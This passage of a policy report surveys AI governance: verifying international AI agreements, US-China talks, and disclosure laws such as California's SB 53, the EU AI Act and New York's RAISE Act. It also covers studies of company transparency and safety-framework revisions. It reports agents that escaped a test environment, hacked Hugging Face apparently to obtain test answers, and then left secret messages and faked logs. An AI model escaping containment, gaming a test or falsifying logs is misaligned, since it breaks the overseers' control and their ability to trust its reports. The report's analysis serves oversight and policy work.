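| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that shares knowledge or chips risks the recipient misusing them. A joint project is easier to check because its members normally see how it uses their contributions.

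Harack and colleagues find that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative technology. One scheme for verifying rules on data centres would require new single-purpose checking hardware inside the centres and a jointly verified facility that could examine computations without revealing their contents. They also find that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, whatever happens in data centres. Finally, they find that near-term research and policy can make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

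The "yes" for data centres therefore depends on work that governments have not yet done. Five years of serious work starting in December 2026 would end in late 2031, about when the opportunity to require governance features in chips closes in Ansari's pessimistic scenario. The study does not independently confirm MIRI's conclusions, because Scher is one of its 27 authors. But it agrees with Ansari's more cautious review that states could not reliably verify limits on training today.

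### Which nuclear tools carry over

People often propose an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools, without judging whether such an agency is a good idea. For each counterpart, she considers how technically complex it would be, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start. Many of the IAEA's tools measure nuclear material directly and do not carry over to AI, because chips give off no radiation.

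The agency's Open Source Information System collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology. It updates twice a day and tags each item, and analysts correct the tags. Krawec rates the chances of an AI version as high because researchers could build one without permission from any government or company. Epoch AI already does part of this for data centres, using satellite images and permit records.

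States can also tell the agency more than their agreements require, for example about shipping routes or exports of uranium ore. For AI, Krawec suggests companies could voluntarily publish more about misuse, outside audits and attempts to break their models' safeguards. She rates this moderately feasible, because system cards have already made some disclosure normal but companies can still choose what to leave out.

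She gives the lowest rating to physical inventory listings, in which nuclear plants itemise all their material. In the AI equivalent, a developer or data-centre operator would submit a confidential list of its chips, memory and network equipment to an international body. No such body exists, and companies would have little reason to comply unless it could compel them. MIRI's estimate that a chip registry would take less than a year is much more optimistic, but Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already want an agreement, whereas Krawec considers what could happen now.

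Krawec's ratings measure how easily people could adopt a tool, not how much it would reveal. News reports and voluntary statements are easy to collect, but a state hiding a training run would keep it out of both. The agency overcomes this weakness by comparing open sources with official declarations and its own inspection results. An AI database would be much more useful if inspectors could make the same comparisons.

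### Accounting for plutonium and for chips

A made-up example shows how far the comparison between nuclear and AI inventories extends. For nuclear material, inspectors take the opening stock, add what the plant received, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what they find. They could do the same with chips:

| | Plutonium at a plant | H100 chips at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the last inspection | 500 kg | 50,000 |
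| Received since | 100 kg | 10,000 |
| Shipped since | 80 kg | 2,000 |
| Expected stock | 520 kg | 58,000 |
| Stock found | 517 kg | 57,400 |
| Missing | 3 kg | 600 |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which comes in powders and solutions that are difficult to measure exactly. The missing three kilograms may therefore be a measurement error. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can demand an explanation for each of the 600. A small loss of chips also matters less. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, while 600 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 13 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

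The comparison between chips and plutonium fails because chips can be used to break the rules without leaving the data centre. A country that wants to make a bomb from its declared plutonium has to remove it from the declared stock, but a data centre operator can train a forbidden model for a month, return to permitted work, and present every chip at the next inspection.

Inspectors would therefore also need to account for chip-hours. The 57,400 remaining chips could work for about 503 million hours a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 14% of the total, so inspectors would have to confirm what the chips were doing for more than 86% of the year. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for about 98.6%. If the country could combine ten such sites, it could hide the 10^26 FLOP run by diverting only 1.4% of the chip-hours at each. Inspectors would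 have to reconstruct a year of computing, whereas nuclear inspectors can usually confirm a stock by measuring it.

### Copying, secrecy and distrust

Krawec notes that critics often reject the nuclear comparison because of differences in technology, enforcement, and the role of governments. One major difference is that software can be copied almost effortlessly, so stealing a model, unlike stealing plutonium, doesn't reduce the owner's supply. Harack and colleagues reply that a model is no use without chips, which states can control. This is a good answer for training and large-scale use, but not for open-weight models that people already run at home. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing model weights inside closely monitored data centres, but this works only for models whose weights have never left those centres.

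Civilian and military uses of AI also overlap. The nuclear regime deals with a similar problem, since the same technology can make fuel for power stations or bombs. But reactor fuel normally needs further processing before it will work in a bomb, while one AI model can plan both deliveries and air strikes on the same chips. If a treaty exempted military data centres, a government could move forbidden training there, but including them would require generals to let foreigners check some of their most secret work.

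This conflict between openness and security is the central political problem for some of the agreements that Harack and colleagues study. They propose letting inspectors verify that a computation followed the rules without seeing what it was for. They also recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible, so that a visit reveals less. Both sides would still have to trust the checking equipment, and each might suspect the other of building in a hidden flaw. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides examine the designs and test finished chips. A small monitoring processor suits this better than an advanced AI chip because its simpler design is easier to secure.

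Verification exists for governments that distrust each other, so distrust between rivals is not a decisive objection to it, but it does make starting difficult. The tools take years to develop, and a government may not want to pay for them before it expects an agreement. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the newsletter amodo, reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Export controls help verification by keeping chips in fewer countries, but they are also one of the main disputes between the US and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most.

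### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024, the United States and China reached a narrow agreement about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, recommended building on it. Wider talks grew out of President Trump's summit with President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

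On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The same day, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump as wanting to leave the subject "exactly where it is". Two days later, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026; Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, though some experts considered the steps important.

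Nearly two months later, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A country can use such a channel to report an accident quickly and prevent a misunderstanding, but the other country cannot use it to discover unreported accidents.

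On 10 November, before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

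The most specific commitment concerned weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work. The commitment is close to the kind of agreement that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. An inspector could not easily tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice.

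None of the terms made public by early December let either country inspect the other's data centres, count its chips or check its training runs. The proposed exchange on testing may be the most useful starting point. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in July that shared methods of testing for dangerous abilities would be one of the most valuable results of the talks. Harack and colleagues rate the sharing of knowledge about risks as verifiable now, within political limits. Such an exchange could give both sides common tests to write into a later agreement.

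Researchers are trying to prepare for that stage. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each country could check. They recommend further research and testing, involving officials and companies, to find arrangements that both countries would accept. "Minimum guardrails" would be hard to check because neither president has defined them.

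## Disclosure and incident-reporting laws and their enforcement so far

California, New York and the European Union have written duties for frontier developers into law, while the United States and China are still only discussing guardrails. Most of these duties concern transparency. Developers must publish safety policies, describe their tests, and report serious incidents to officials. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's since August. An early test of both laws came that summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company during an internal evaluation.

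### From the 2023 order to SB 53

The first American requirement to report on frontier models came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to report their largest training runs, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected their models' weights. Congress had not written this requirement into law, so President Trump was able to end it by revoking the order in January 2025.

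California had meanwhile tried to pass a stricter law. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, SB 1047 would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill in September 2024.

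State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the earlier bill, returned with a narrower one, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It has no shutdown requirement. A California State Assembly analysis describes an early version that required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety policies, but legislators removed the audits before the final vote. Large developers must now disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments, and they can comply by disclosing that none did.

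### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). "Large" developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, including affiliated companies, have more duties. The table lists the main duties in the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* and LegiScan's *Bill Text* reproduce.

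| Duty | Who must comply | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
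| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Urgent warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

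The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so the state can enforce promises that used to be voluntary. This also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

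Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. The state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose how they do it, and public bodies check what they claim. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives no agency a right to test a model or inspect a developer's records, which limits this checking. The report concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation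 and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Whistleblowers

Employees could do some of the checking that officials cannot. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and inform directors each quarter. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

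A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An engineer on another team who sees a dangerous result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. This is a serious gap because much of the dangerous conduct open to a developer is legal. Still, "illusion" is too strong for the law as a whole, since the safety staff it protects are the people most likely to know about a hidden problem.

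### A hack that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, ask whether state law obliged OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

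- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

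Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only deception could have made the hack reportable. Arnold and Llerena thought one could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and that the test was meant to measure hacking skill rather than elicit deception. But they doubted that a single hack with limited damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

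The evidence of deception became stronger later in August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state could reasonably look at the question again, but it would still have to decide whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased, and the statute provides no way to measure that.

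Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to find out how dangerous an incident was, but the law requires one only if the danger is already clear. The definitions of the first and third kinds of incident have a similar flaw. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been injured, the developer would not have to tell California, even though a later warning might come too late to help.

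SB 53's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report later without breaking the rule. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The report must include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, so OpenAI would not have had to explain how the agents escaped or whether it had missed earlier warnings.

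Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when no harm has followed, and would let regulators adjust the list of reportable events and demand further details. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That concern is fair, since too many minor reports could make the serious ones harder to notice. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could start with a simple notice when a fast report would distract staff from containing the problem, then send a fuller report once the incident is over or if officials ask for it.

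Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. It defined safety incidents more broadly, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. But it too applied only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument. The audits would probably have made more difference, because an auditor could have examined the company's safeguards before the agents escaped.

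OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. After the hack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Complaints and investigations in the states

The earliest public allegation under SB 53 concerned a different model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026 the website Intelligibberish argued, in *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), that OpenAI had rated the model high-risk and then released it without following its own framework's requirements for that risk level. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require what critics thought it did. The case shows how much enforcement depends on the framework's wording, because the developer writes the rule, interprets it first, and gains from any ambiguity, while the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the company's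 reading was wrong.

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In August the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The public cannot easily check, because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The first incident summary may contain very little if few incidents qualify.

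State prosecutors have also used their general powers. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face hack. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which is legally binding (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Although Alabama has no frontier-AI law, its subpoena could obtain more information about the hack than SB 53's short incident report. But such investigations begin only after an incident becomes public, and the public learned of OpenAI's role in the hack because OpenAI disclosed it.

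In September Newsom ordered California agencies to draft safety plans that revive parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would build on SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill and expects it to pass in similar form once legislators fix some technical problems. He also describes SB 27, a much more aggressive bill introduced the same day that would limit the computing power companies devote to AI research and let the government slow the growth of capabilities.

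### The European Union's wider powers

The EU's AI Act covers more models than SB 53 and gives officials much stronger powers. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, its developer must also:

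- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will
- test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and tampering

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each model before release. They must also report serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days and serious harm to health or property within 15. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, even if nobody is injured, so the code's incident rules fit the Hugging Face hack much better than SB 53's do. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code. Meta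 declined, but the Act still applies to it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times the maximum California could seek for one violation.

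The first use of these powers may come soon. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that by mid-October the AI Office was inquiring into how OpenAI and Anthropic contain and test their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month. The incidents under review include the attack on Hugging Face and intrusions at three other firms.

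Some lawyers dispute that the Act covers this conduct. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during internal tests. The Commission can answer that, under the Act's preamble, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI would reply that it never planned a real-world test and that the agents left the test environment against its wishes.

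The Commission's case is stronger for models that were already on the market, because the exemption applies only before release. For an unreleased model, the exemption's plain wording favours the companies. If they win on that point, European law would constrain unreleased models least, although these are usually a developer's most capable. The duties already applied when the hack took place, but the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so the companies may also contest any fine on that ground.

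### New York's RAISE Act

New York has copied most of California's definitions and improved on some of its procedures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with a new state office, and privately held ones must name anyone who owns 5% or more.

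This office, DIGIT, can write regulations, including rules that require more information after an incident. Without waiting for the legislature, it could therefore fix the thin reports that Arnold and Llerena criticise. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

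### Federal proposals

Congress could override these state laws before anyone has tested them properly. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would limit state law in exchange for federal audits of frontier developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would block state and local rules aimed specifically at AI model development for three years after enactment. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. The White House argues that conflicting state laws would hold back American companies. A single national standard would be simpler, and compulsory audits would fill the largest gap in SB 53. But if Congress blocked the state laws before federal auditors were ready, there would be less oversight in the meantime than there is now.

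A separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, had not become law either. The federal government is better placed to handle threats to national security because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, states often lack the expertise, resources and political standing to do so. A report that stays in a state office may therefore never reach anyone who can act on it. To improve on the state laws, a federal law would need to require reports in more circumstances and send them to a body better able to respond.

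### Who reads the reports

Incident reports achieve little, even when well designed, if the office that receives them cannot understand or question them. Under SB 53, California divides the work among three bodies that mainly do other things. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Attorney General enforces the law, and the California Department of Technology advises each year on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. Attorney General Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme, according to *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was already investigating xAI over sexualised images that its Grok chatbot had generated. That investigation is unrelated to SB 53 but may need the same staff.

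New York's dedicated office, DIGIT, is very new. In September, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire, a former compliance chief at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Enforcement was due to begin a little over three months later. The state's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

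National institutes have more technical expertise but weaker powers. The UK government set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models mainly through voluntary agreements, and Congress gave the center's predecessor only about $10 million for 2024. The EU's AI Office combines testing with legal powers. In 2024 the Commission planned to give it more than 140 staff, but many of them would work on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act. These early figures suggest that governments did not fund expertise in proportion to legal power, though they are a poor guide to what each body can do today.

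Sharing information would help small offices. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law lets DIGIT pass summaries of internal-use risk to other government agencies. California's law lists incident reports and whistleblower reports among the documents that officials may send to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it leaves out the internal-use summaries, which are the only regular reports the state receives about unreleased models.

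## Studies of what developers publish and what they leave out

California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so what developers choose to write matters a great deal. Researchers have scored how much companies disclose about their main models, graded the promises in safety frameworks, and compared successive versions of the same framework.

### What companies disclose about their models

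*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. (A "foundation model" is a general-purpose model that others can build on.) Of the 100, 34 concern the resources that went into a company's main model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. One indicator covers the amount of computation used in the final training run.

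The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average score was 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the whole industry reveals little about training data, training computation, how people use the models, and how the models affect society. The table gives average scores for these topics and some others.

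| Topic | Average score | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight of 13 disclosed nothing |
| How people use the model | 25% | None gave detailed figures on the amount of use |
| Computation and energy | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the computation used in the final training run |
| Impact, including which products and customers use the model | 29% | Four disclosed nothing |
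| Risks | 32% | Four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model |
| Safeguards added to the model | 37% | Three published tests of how well their safeguards worked |
| Capabilities | 40% | Twelve published test results, but none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data |
| Release | 69% | All published terms of use and a log of changes to the model |

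Companies disclose most where it helps them sell a model or protects them in court. Good test results attract customers, while a published risk assessment could help someone sue the company.

Without the missing computation figures, the public cannot tell which models have crossed a regulatory compute threshold. Google told the researchers that such figures, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. A confidential report to a regulator would meet that objection.

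IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything about a model that cost about $10 million to build. It is weaker evidence about what frontier developers could disclose, because they have more valuable secrets. Wan and colleagues note that companies are most opaque about computation for the models that probably used the most of it.

The total score is also a poor measure of how well outsiders can oversee a company. Disclosing water use earns as much as disclosing the level of risk at which the company would refuse to release a model. Publishing a model's weights earns a point too, although the developer can never take them back.

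### How much disclosure fell

The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. The nine companies in both editions fell five or six points on average, to about 49. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by another eight or nine points. The departure of five companies that had scored well in 2024 accounts for the remaining three points or so.

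Even the loss of five or six points is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed. Only nine stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones. Some indicators also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for vaguely describing what its model can do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The decline among the nine companies was also driven by just two of them. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37, while the other seven gained about two points on average because of large rises at IBM and Writer. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports compiled by the team scored about half as much as those written by companies. Part of that gap reflects real secrecy. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log, companies that wrote their own reports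 averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. OpenAI no longer named its computing provider, AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports, down from 74% a year earlier. The evidence supports a decline in transparency at several important companies, but not a 17-point fall across the industry.

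These scores are for models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, before California's law took effect. Wan and colleagues expected scores to rise in later editions because the EU requires summaries of training data.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

A company could score well on the index and still promise very little about how it will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion had a checklist, and the graders chose one of seven scores from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. Two researchers graded the frameworks, two others reviewed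 the grades, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table shows the median and this combined best score for each of the four equally weighted parts of the assessment, with examples of what nearly all the companies missed.

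| Part of the assessment | Median | Combined best | What nearly all companies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | A process for finding unknown kinds of risk before release: none scored above 10% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | A maximum acceptable risk, stated as a probability and a severity: none scored above 10% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings: all scored 0% |
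| Governance | 20% | 75% | A central team coordinating all risk management: one scored 50%, the rest 25% or less |

A maximum acceptable risk could be less than a 1% chance per year of damage above $500 million. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Their plans against loss of control were weaker still, with a median score of 6%.

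The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. But this does not excuse the gaps in governance, where companies could copy what banks already do. Seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing about internal audits, and eight contained nothing about an executive responsible for risk. The combined best score for governance is high because a few companies have such arrangements. For example, G42 has a risk committee of senior managers, and OpenAI has a board committee that can review safety decisions and a board that can reverse them.

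The rankings deserve less weight than these gaps. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 21%, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave them 20% and 5%. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Most importantly, the graders assessed whether a company described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could get credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was too high to stop a dangerous model.

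Vague wording also makes a framework harder to enforce, because a company that says only that it "may" pause development under stated conditions has made no promise it could break. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell short. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision to xAI.

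### How the promises have changed

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new frameworks of the two companies that revised theirs during the study. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it had removed that commitment. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020 to 2024 rates. Its next version dropped the number and the dates.

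Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often companies fail to tell readers about such changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version that could be found of the same twelve companies' frameworks, along with whatever the companies published to explain each revision. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered one of six things:

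- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

Zhu classified each material change by what someone would learn from the company's explanation alone. A change is "announced" if the reader would learn that this commitment changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the company named the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. It is "silent" if the company published an explanation that left the change out.

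Let M be the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones. The silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

For example, version 3.1 of Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was published in April 2026. It left 56 commitments materially unchanged, weakened four and added one, so M, the number of material changes, is 5. Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, so both rates are zero. In the changelog and the short entry in the version history, Anthropic announced three of the changes and partially announced a fourth, about how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports. It did not mention the fifth there, which altered the comparison that decides whether a risk report must cover an internal model. For a reader who had only those two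 sources, the strict rate would be (1 + 1) / 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate 1 / 5, or 20%.

Most of the revisions Zhu traced had no redline. The table covers the eight for which the company published some other explanation. The last column gives the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved |
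|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

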